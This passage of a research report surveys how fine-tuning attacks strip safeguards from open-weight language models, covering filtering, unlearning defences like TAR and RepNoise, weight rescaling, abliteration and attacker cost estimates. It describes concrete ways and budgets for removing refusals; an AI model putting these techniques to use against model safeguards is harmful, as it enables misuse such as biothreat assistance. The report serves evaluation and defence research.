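Rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions, at 69.3% against 68.9%. Rescaling the unfiltered model by a factor of 1/24 made it train more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had already been trained on all the biology. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier study's resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", and that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once an attacker can rescale.

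The test shows only that a gap in training speed between two models can come from the scale of their weights, which an attacker can change with almost no compute. Such a gap therefore doesn't prove that missing knowledge slows the attack, but the test doesn't show that missing knowledge had no effect.

One reason is the held-out questions, which are a better test of whether the model learned biology or only memorized the answers it had seen. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score on them from 45.3% to 54.0%, which cut its gap to the unfiltered model's 60.0% from about 15 points to 6. The remaining gap amounts to six of the 100 questions, and the filtered model's score had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, so the gap could be real or mostly noise.

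Another problem is that the test used all 1,273 questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because a model can guess the answer from the options. A model that learned only to pick the longest answer would score about 46%, roughly the unscaled filtered model's final score on the held-out questions. The attack may therefore have partly taught the model to guess answers from the options.

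The comparison is also uneven, because the filtered model had a scaling factor that helped it, while the unfiltered model had either no rescaling or a factor that slowed it down. An attacker could rescale the unfiltered model too, and might speed it up by as much. Measuring what filtering adds would require comparing the best attack on each model, but none of the four conditions includes a helpful rescaling of the unfiltered model.

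Finally, this attack was far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues reported. Even at 200 tokens per question, the model processed under a quarter of a million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 305 million in the original study. It trained on test questions instead of scientific papers, and with plain gradient descent, which people rarely use to fine-tune language models. The unscaled models were also not far apart at 293 steps. The filtered model took 150 steps to reach 60% on the training questions and the unfiltered model took 125, a difference of one measurement interval, since the researchers measured accuracy only every 25 steps. The claim that filtered models resist 10,000 steps of training on papers remains untested under rescaling.

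### Where filtering can still raise the cost

Rosati and colleagues describe the theorem as a limit on what information removal can certify by itself, and say that filtering and unlearning may still be useful. Either can slow an attack in practice by raising the loss from which it starts or changing how the model responds to training. But a guarantee would still need a limit on how much progress each training step can make. One attempt to impose such a limit raised the curvature of the loss, but an attacker can undo this by adding layers.

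The theorem also does not change what zero information implies for a model that nobody has retrained. If the model's representation of a set of questions reveals nothing about the answers, no prompt or decoder that relies on that representation can do better than guessing. An attacker has to supply the missing information, either in the prompt or through training.

The theorem also counts only training steps, but an attacker needs data and compute too. Suppose the harmful knowledge consists of 1,000 arbitrary yes-or-no facts, and nothing in the model or its training data bears on any of them. An attacker who has 600 of the facts can teach the model those 600, but it will still be right only half the time on the other 400, whatever the optimizer, learning rate or scaling of the weights. This sets a lower bound on the data the attacker needs. It sets no useful bound on steps, because a single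 large batch can contain all 1,000 facts.

Real biology is less arbitrary than this. A model that has read general textbooks can infer some of what a filter removed, and each paper an attacker adds may help with questions that the paper doesn't answer directly. The benefit of filtering therefore depends on how much of the hazardous material can be inferred from the harmless material left in. None of these experiments measured that directly, though the held-out questions in the rescaling test come closest. Rescaling can change how fast the model learns from the questions it is trained on, but it cannot supply facts that neither the weights nor the attacker's data contain.

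## Independent attacks with larger budgets and different settings

The developers of a defence usually choose the attacks that test it. Other researchers have since attacked many of the same models with different random seeds, learning rates and budgets, and found most of them less resistant than the developers had reported. According to a review by Casper and colleagues that *TamperBench* cites, papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

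### Repeating the defenders' own tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined the defences TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, and RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activations on harmful questions towards random noise. They downloaded the defended models that the developers had released and attacked them only with fine-tuning, which the developers claimed both defences could resist.

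The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Its code presented the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At learning rates of 0.00006 and 0.00008, the most harmful model from the five runs was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The published result was genuine, since it fell within the range of the five runs, but it favoured the defence.

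The results for TAR were similar. Tamirisa and colleagues reported three 1,000-step attacks on the biology version. Two failed completely, and one raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025) found that models with TAR were more resistant than models with no safeguard, but that the same attack succeeded under some initializations and failed under others.

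An unreliable attack costs more than a reliable one. If a run succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average, so an attack that costs $1.33 per run and works one time in five costs about $6.65 per success. This fivefold increase is far smaller than a defender would infer from seeing four attacks in five fail.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training code with the widely used Hugging Face trainer, keeping the model, data and main settings the same. RepNoise was then as vulnerable as the undefended model, and attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently.

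In some failed attacks on TAR, the gradients were extremely large in the first few training steps and the loss jumped, probably because such large updates damaged the model before it could learn anything. A learning-rate schedule with a gentler start removed most of the jump, and the attack then largely recovered the WMDP-Bio score every time. TAR's protection may therefore have come mainly from instability at the start of training, which people who fine-tune models routinely try to avoid.

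Qi and colleagues also varied the training data to test whether the defences had removed anything. Training on unrelated text cannot restore knowledge that a model no longer has. When they fine-tuned the TAR model on its "retain set", the text its developers used to preserve its other abilities, its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Both models had evidently kept much of what the defences were supposed to remove, so an attacker would not need hazardous material to train on.

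The test format also affected the score. The first version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the same as guessing, when given the questions as plain text. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answer from the whole reply, the score rose above 45% without fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found biology text in the retain set, and they released a second version without it. That version stayed near the level of guessing in both formats, but it often gave nonsensical replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It had also lost more general ability than the 12-point drop in general knowledge suggested:

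| Test | Original model | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The last row shows that a model protected against one kind of misuse can become more compliant with others. The biology version of TAR was not meant to strengthen refusals in general, and its training seems to have weakened them.

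### The same defence at five learning rates

In their February 2026 paper on curvature, Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences. They ran the relearning attack described earlier at five learning rates, with three random seeds each. The attack ends when the model passes 60% on held-out WMDP-Bio questions or after 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps for some of the models.

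| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | not reached | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | not reached | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | not reached | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Strongly filtered model | | | | not reached | 126 |

(Gradient difference is an unlearning method that raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on other text. The filtered model is the one from *Deep Ignorance*.)

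TAR looks almost impossible to retrain if it is tested only at the lowest learning rate, where its score rose from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. At five times that rate, the same model passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at ten times the rate it did so after about 66. The attacker needed no additional data or hardware to use the higher rates.

"Not reached" can also describe very different outcomes. RMU's score at the lowest rate was 55.8% when the run stopped and would probably have passed 60% with a little more training, whereas TAR's score had hardly moved. Rosati and colleagues also list each model's final score because a table with only the step limit would not show this difference.

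TAR slowed the attack. With the best learning rate for each model, the attack took about 66 steps against TAR, compared with 10 or fewer against the undefended model. Part of this gap exists because the undefended model started closer to the target, at 48.2%. Even so, 66 steps would take about half a minute and cost less than three cents if each step processed as much text as in the $1.33 attack.

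The filtered model is similarly sensitive to the learning rate. It withstood 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only about 126 at three times that rate, the highest Rosati and colleagues tried. It might have withstood even fewer at a higher rate. The comparison also lacks an unfiltered version of the same model, so it can't show how much of the delay came from filtering.

Averages can also mislead. Gradient difference averaged 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248, and the average final score was 57.4%, so at least one run never reached the target. These numbers fit two runs that succeeded after about 80 steps and a third that still hadn't succeeded after 510, which leaves the average far from all three. The average also counts the failed run as a success at step 510, even though that run is only known to need more than 510 steps. The median, about 80, avoids this problem as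 long as more than half of the runs succeed.

The pattern was even stronger for harmful answers. After 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate, a classifier flagged 9.8% of the RepNoise model's replies as harmful. The share passed 60% after about 216 steps at five times that rate, and after about 63 steps at 30 times. Some of the same researchers had developed RepNoise, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak. But they also had an interest in SpecDef, the only method in the comparison to withstand the attack at all five rates, which it does by making nearly all fine-tuning unstable.

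### Fifteen defences and four kinds of training objective

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if an attacker simply trains for longer. They began by reviewing fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025. Twelve of the fifteen mainly try to keep the model harmless under attack, and the other three (CTRAP, SEAM and SDD) try to make an attack ruin the model's general ability. The methods look very different, but Zloczower and colleagues sort their training objectives into four templates:

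| What the defender trains for | Examples | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour survives small changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | The size of the changes |
| Activations on harmful text carry no useful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | The activations at the time of the defence |
| The model has some wanted property after a short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | The length of the simulated attack |
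| Learning from harmful data damages other abilities | SEAM, SDD | A learned link between the two |

The limit is easiest to see in the first template, where the defender minimizes

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{c}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and $\mathcal{L}_{c}$ is the model's loss on general tasks. The weight change $\delta$ is the worst one in a set $\Delta$ that the defender chooses, such as all changes below a given size. If training succeeds, the model stays safe under any change in $\Delta$. The objective puts no condition on changes outside $\Delta$, and an attacker can keep training until the weights have moved that far.

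In the third template, the defender controls what the model is like after a simulated attack, which may last one step or 64, but a real attacker can take thousands of steps. In the fourth, the defender trains the model to associate harmful progress with general failure, and further training may undo that association like any other.

This argument explains why none of the fifteen methods guarantees lasting protection, but not how soon the protection ends. The four objectives don't determine whether the weights leave the protected region after a hundred training steps or a million.

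### Continuing the attack for three epochs

To find out, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. The attack, the same one used for the earlier cost estimate, makes three passes through its harmful examples. They ran it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 attacks on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

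They tested each model at 21 points during the attack. At each point, the model answered 1,000 new harmful prompts, and a judge model rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to the harmful request. They measured capability as the average score on four multiple-choice tests.

In all 72 attacks, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most cases harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, about as early as in the undefended model, so many of the defences caused little delay.

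The result was clearest on Llama-3.1. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model finished with a harmfulness of 0.528 and the six defended models with between 0.515 and 0.527, a difference too small to matter in practice.

The other models gave more varied results, and the capability scores are needed to interpret them. These four attacks all used the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
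|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, because the model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse under attack, but here the model lost only about seven points of capability.

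VAA on Qwen3 is closer to a successful defence. The attacked model ended up no better than guessing on the capability tests, where guessing would score slightly above 0.25. An attacker could have kept a copy from around when its harmfulness peaked, though that copy may already have lost much of its ability.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, as harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at all three learning rates. But the defence reduced the model's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, so a developer would have to release a much weaker model to get this protection.

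The criterion "more harmful at the end than at release" is easy to meet. An increase of 0.022 meets it, although no attacker would be satisfied with so small a change. Zloczower and colleagues set no threshold for success, so the count of 72 out of 72 shows that protection eroded in every case but doesn't provide a hitting time for any model.

They ran each attack with a single random seed. One successful run is enough to show that a defence can fail, so more runs would not change the conclusion about Vaccine. But Qi and colleagues found that an attack can fail with one seed and succeed with another, so the exception for VAA on Zephyr needs more runs before anyone relies on it. VAA might also fail there under a longer attack or with different data.

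The choice of defended models also limits the findings. Zloczower and colleagues tested none of the methods from the second template. They also had to adapt SAM-unlearning to discourage harmful answers, because its developers had built it to remove biology knowledge. For four of the defences, they chose the settings partly using the same capability questions that appear in the results.

*TamperBench* directly compares small and large budgets. It tuned two defences against the deliberately weak 64-step attack, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Under that attack, Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences ended with a harmfulness of 0.82 or higher. Booster could be useful to a company whose customers might upload a few harmful examples by accident, but these results give no reason to expect it to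 stop someone who sets out to remove the safeguards.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some safeguards also fail without any training, so even an accurate measure of the compute, data and training steps needed for fine-tuning may overstate what an attacker needs.

### What makes a cost claim checkable

Qi and colleagues compare evaluating a defended model to rating a safe. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it states the tools and the time, even though it doesn't mean that nobody can open the safe. A claim about a defended model can be equally specific, so others can try to refute it by finding a faster attack within the stated limits.

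The most useful evidence for such a claim is a cost curve, which plots harmfulness and capability against how much training the attacker has done. The table below gives an example, with scores invented to show how to read such a curve. The steps after zero come from the schedule Zloczower and colleagues used, and the rent assumes LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model, as before.

| Steps | Rent | Undefended, harmfulness | Defended at a low rate, harmfulness | Defended at a high rate, harmfulness | Defended at a high rate, capability |
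|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 60% |
| 33 | 1 cent | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 60% |
| 104 | 3 cents | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 60% |
| 331 | 9 cents | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 59% |
| 1,057 | 28 cents | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 57% |
| 3,375 | 90 cents | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 49% |

Suppose an attack succeeds if harmfulness passes 0.4 while capability falls by no more than five points. At the high rate, the attack succeeds by step 1,057. By step 3,375 the model has lost 11 points, so a tester who looked only at the end would record a failure, but a real attacker would use a copy saved earlier. Testers therefore have to measure capability at every point along the curve and let the attacker choose where to stop.

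At the low learning rate, harmfulness never passes 0.4, so the result should be reported as "not reached within 3,375 steps at this learning rate". Statisticians call such a result censored because the test ended before the event happened. Rosati and colleagues mark unfinished runs this way in their October 2026 paper on removing information. Reporting "3,375 steps" would understate how long this attack takes, and "resists fine-tuning" would ignore the results in the next column.

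The undefended model passes the threshold somewhere between steps 33 and 104, and the defended one between steps 331 and 1,057. The defence multiplied the number of steps needed by at least 3 and at most 32. More closely spaced measurements would narrow that range. The attacker's maximum cost rose from 3 cents to 28 cents.

Early measurements from a long run can also overstate how many steps a short attack needs. Zloczower and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 337 steps, so their early measurements come from a model that had been training at very low rates. An attacker who planned to stop at step 300 would reach the full rate much sooner. Once testers know roughly where the curve crosses the threshold, they could get a better estimate from a few shorter runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule.

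The table has only two learning rates for the defended model, which is risky, as the results for TAR show. A better search keeps raising the rate until training starts to ruin the model. If the fastest success comes at the highest rate tested, the search stopped too early. *TamperBench* automates this kind of search. It tries 40 sets of training settings for each combination of model and attack, then keeps the set that produces the most harmful model without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search can select a useless model. In one case, the settings that maximized harmfulness cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%.

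Each column also needs several random seeds. The share of runs that succeed and the number of steps in the fastest successful run are more informative than an average, because an attacker can repeat a failed run. Averaging over different attacks has the same weakness, especially if many are alike. Of the 28 attacks behind TAR's average score, 20 trained on the same dataset with different settings.

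The search should also include changes to the weights that take little compute, such as the rescaling that made BERT-Tiny relearn faster. A tester can vary the scaling factor along with the learning rate.

The remaining comparison, with a model trained from scratch, shows how much of a head start the released weights still give. The scrubbed BERT-Tiny classifier relearned its missing categories much faster than a network with random weights could learn them, so the scrubbing had left much of the benefit of earlier training in place. This test takes very little compute for a small classifier, but for a large language model it would mean repeating the pretraining, so testers would have to use a much smaller model or estimate the compute instead.

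Zloczower and colleagues also quote advice from research on adversarial inputs, which is to double the number of attack iterations and check that the success rate doesn't rise. An open-weight model would fail this check at some budget, because enough training can always make it harmful. The check still helps show whether an attack failed or stopped too early. If harmfulness is still rising in the last rows of the table, as it is at the low rate, the tester hasn't yet found how harmful the attack can make the model.

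### Automating the curve with TamperTest

*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) automates measuring such curves. The user names a model, an attack and a set of tests in a configuration file. The software fine-tunes the model for 500 steps and runs the tests every 100 steps. In the published experiments, the attacks updated all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00002. The tests were WMDP-Bio for hazardous knowledge and MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC for capability, with 100 questions from each.

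TamperTest condenses each curve into one number. At every step $t$ it multiplies a safety score, which is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, by the average capability score, and then adds up the results over the attack:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. The published values are so small that they must be averages per step. Multiplying the two scores means that a model must be both safe and useful to rank highly.

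Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence, came first with a score of 0.358. A version of Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations while teaching it to behave safely, scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. The gap between these two Llama models means little with only 100 questions per test. TAR came last, with 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text.

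TAR's result also shows a problem with the safety score, which counts invalid answers as protection. TAR's average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. A model that scores so far below chance on multiple-choice questions has probably stopped giving valid answers. TAR ended up at the bottom of the ranking because its capability score fell to 0.144.

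A single number also can't replace the curve. Suppose two models both keep a capability of 0.6. One scores 30% on WMDP-Bio for the first 250 steps and 60% for the last 250, and the other scores 45% throughout. Both have a TRI of 0.33. But if the threshold for a successful attack is 60%, the attack succeeds on the first model after 250 steps and never succeeds on the second within the budget.

TamperTest therefore saves most of the work of producing a curve, which is more useful than the ranking for claims about how much compute, data or training an attack requires. Its standard run stops at 500 steps and uses one learning rate. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the TRI stayed stable when they varied the attack settings, but a stable average over 500 steps doesn't rule out a faster attack at a learning rate they didn't try. To state what an attack on a defended model requires, a developer would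 still have to combine these measurements with a search like TamperBench's, repeat the best attacks with several seeds, and run them well past 500 steps.

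## Released models and the budgets of real attackers

Most of the defended models above are research prototypes. Widely downloaded open-weight models rely mainly on ordinary safety training, and few of their developers have reported what happens when someone fine-tunes them for harm. OpenAI is an exception, because it attacked gpt-oss in this way before releasing the model in August 2025.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

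Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect harmful data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, to test whether the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could reach the capability level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

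The biology training described in the first section raised many scores but left the model below that level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as OpenAI's o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that typically involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. Scores on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks that require a sequence of break-ins, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

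According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also showed a draft to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

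The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates how much danger gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, which might also have become more dangerous. But a real attacker could make gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. Their datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

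The experiment measured how capable the model could become with a large budget, not the smallest budget that would make it dangerous. No run reached High capability, so the results put no upper or lower bound on the budget needed to reach that level. OpenAI did succeed in removing refusals, but left cost estimates for attackers with few resources to later work.

The assumed budget is also hard to reconcile with another assumption, that the attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $6.2 million at the late-2026 rental price of $2.95 an hour. That is also a seven-figure sum, so an attacker at the top of the assumed range could afford the final training run and would lack only the data, the expertise and the money for failed attempts.

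### What developers have reported since

In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests, developers could overlook how harmful a model can become, or add superficial safeguards that do well only in evaluations.

At least one developer has reported such a test for a later release. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab described a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst-case capabilities of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It also ran internal evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

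In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not specify in their account of the release whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning.

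Thinking Machines Lab took a similar approach in November. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could use and fine-tune the model through the company's service while outside testing continued, and the company planned to publish the weights a week later. Staging a release this way gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model, but it doesn't make the weights any harder to retrain.

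OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both took into account whether their models were more dangerous than the open-weight models already available. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but small increases in risk could add up to a large one over a long series of releases. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

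OpenAI's conclusion may also not apply to newer models. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system released in July 2025, as High in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to 12 months, so they would reach about ChatGPT Agent's general level between January and July 2026. The developer of such a model might not be able to argue that it stays below High after fine-tuning, and would then have to hold back the weights or rely on a safeguard that an attacker can't remove with few resources.

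### Which attackers could pay

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups by resources:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single server and public fine-tuning tools such as LoRA.
- Professional teams can do full fine-tuning and build systems around the model.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and compute comparable to those of the original developer.

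The framework gives no dollar amounts, so the table assumes $1,100 for a skilled developer and $100,000 for a professional team. The first figure is roughly the price of renting a server with eight H100s for a weekend. It would pay for about 850 repeats of the $1.33 attack on an 8-billion-parameter model, enough for a long search for good settings.

| Job | Rent | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals from an undefended 8-billion-parameter model | $1.33 | Skilled developer |
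| Train a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model on biology papers for 10,000 steps | $25 | Skilled developer |
| Undo weight locking on an 8-billion-parameter model (extrapolated) | $3,100 | Professional team |
| Restore a removed subject to an 8-billion-parameter model (extrapolated) | $75,000 | Professional team |
| Pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model | $1.5 million | Well-resourced actor |
| Pretrain gpt-oss-120b | $6.2 million | Well-resourced actor |

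The first two rows come from actual experiments, and a hobbyist could afford both. The two extrapolated rows scale up results from models with 600 million and 254 million parameters, so they are much less certain.

The prices don't include the cost of data. Adding it could move the second row up a level if O'Brien and colleagues' estimate of tens of thousands of dollars is right. Tse and colleagues cite research on removing refusals in which the safety-trained model itself generated the harmful examples for the attack.

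Very large models are harder to attack. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone fill about 25 H100s, which together rent for $74 an hour. Training needs extra memory, so it would cost more. A skilled developer could pay for a few hours, but would have to know how to train a model across several servers. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to remain concentrated among well-resourced actors.

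Researchers disagree about how large an attacker's budget a defence should withstand. Early experiments often gave the attacker one pass through 10,000 examples, which is tiny compared with pretraining. A motivated open-source community could plausibly spend $1 million or more, because many people can contribute and a single company can donate GPU time. A defender might plan for a state or a large terrorist group to spend 1% to 10% of what pretraining cost.

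For gpt-oss-120b, a state budget of 1% to 10% of the pretraining cost is between $62,000 and $620,000, which is less than the community's $1 million. Even at 10%, the state's budget exceeds $1 million only if pretraining cost more than $10 million. A state could spend far more than 10%, or pretrain its own model.

A defence could still be worthwhile against attackers who can't afford to pretrain a model. It would be more useful if governments could detect large training runs, because they could then more easily find an attacker forced to use nearly as much compute as pretraining. No defence tested so far has been shown to force attackers to use close to that much.

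### One attack can serve many users

All these figures are costs per attack, but an attacker can publish the retrained model. If the attack costs $F$, $n$ people use the result and each pays $d$ to run it, then

$$\text{cost per user} = \frac{F}{n} + d$$

A $1 million attack shared among 100,000 people costs each of them $10, plus the cost of running the model, $d$. But whoever ran the attack usually pays its full cost, $F$, and everyone else pays only $d$.

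Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned and shared thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also cite variants made for malicious tasks and evidence that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

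Companies also publish uncensored models. Wallace and colleagues list several, including R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity made by further training DeepSeek R1 to remove political censorship, not safeguards against weapons. The developer of another model on the list used abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Abliteration involves no optimization steps, so a defence tested only against fine-tuning might not protect against it.

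A higher cost can still help by making it less likely that anyone carries out the attack. Suppose 10,000 people could afford an attack, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying it out and publishing the result. At least one will almost certainly do so. With 1,000 people, the chance would be 63%, and with 100 it would be about 10%. Raising the price from $1 to $100 probably excludes few would-be attackers, so it would barely change the chance that someone publishes the result.

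The hardware needed to run a modified model somewhat limits how many people can use a shared copy. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU and the smaller gpt-oss-20b to run on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary users could run modified copies of the smaller model at home. Few could do that with Inkling, whose weights would fill about seven H100s even if compressed as heavily as those of gpt-oss. But someone could host a modified copy and sell access to it, and users would need neither the hardware nor the skill.

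### What a modest cost can prevent

Defences that add only a few dollars to an attacker's costs may still be useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Someone acting on impulse may give up if the released model refuses and removing the refusals would take an afternoon.

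The thousands of shared models weaken this argument, because such a person can download one instead. Modest protection therefore matters most soon after a release, before anyone has published a modified copy, and for models that interest few of the people who make such copies. Skill is also becoming a weaker barrier, since AI agents can increasingly write the training code and work out why a run failed.

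The argument is stronger for the accidental loss of refusals during harmless fine-tuning. A company that adapts a model to its own documents has no wish to get around the safeguards, so it would not search for the learning rate that removes them fastest. If the safeguards survive a few thousand steps of ordinary training, they will probably survive that company's work. The right test in this case is whether refusals remain after typical harmless fine-tuning, and the minimum resources a deliberate attack needs are irrelevant.

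### Whether biosecurity can rely on it

In biosecurity, some people see tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive changes to the weights, mainly as a way to give governments and companies time to strengthen other defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. The argument against relying on it is that attacks cost little to begin with and less every year.

Suppose the goal is to keep the compute cost of an attack above $10,000 for three years. If hardware delivers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the attack has to cost about $27,000 today. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year, or 74-fold over three years, and the attack has to cost about $740,000 today. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered model cost $25. The first figure is about 1,100 times that amount, and the second is about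 30,000 times.

Fine-tuning attacks may not get cheaper as fast as pretraining, because figures like the threefold improvement come from studies of how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level. But the faster decline does lower the ceiling on any defence, which is the cost of training a similar model from scratch. If training a model like gpt-oss-120b costs $6.2 million now and that cost falls 74-fold in three years, an attacker could then train one for about $84,000, however well the original resists fine-tuning.

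Larger models could help the defender by making attacks more expensive. If the attack's cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the $25 attack would cost $2,500 on a model 100 times as large. The first target is still 11 times that amount, and the second is about 300 times that amount. Nobody has established how the cost grows for frontier models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining compute, but pretraining compute grows so quickly with size that the absolute cost could still rise.

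Filtering appeared to improve resistance more than tenfold over earlier methods. Three more improvements of that size would almost reach the first target, even without larger models. That would be fast progress, though, and all developers would have to adopt the new methods before anyone released an equally capable model without them.

It is also unclear how many people a $10,000 barrier would stop. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as a model, and people who can't afford $10,000 of computing may already be unable to afford the rest. Those with enough money for a laboratory and materials may not mind paying another $10,000. Tamper resistance would have to add far more than that to an attacker's costs to deter them, and because modified models can be shared, only one of them has to pay.

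### Attacks and the EU's one-third threshold

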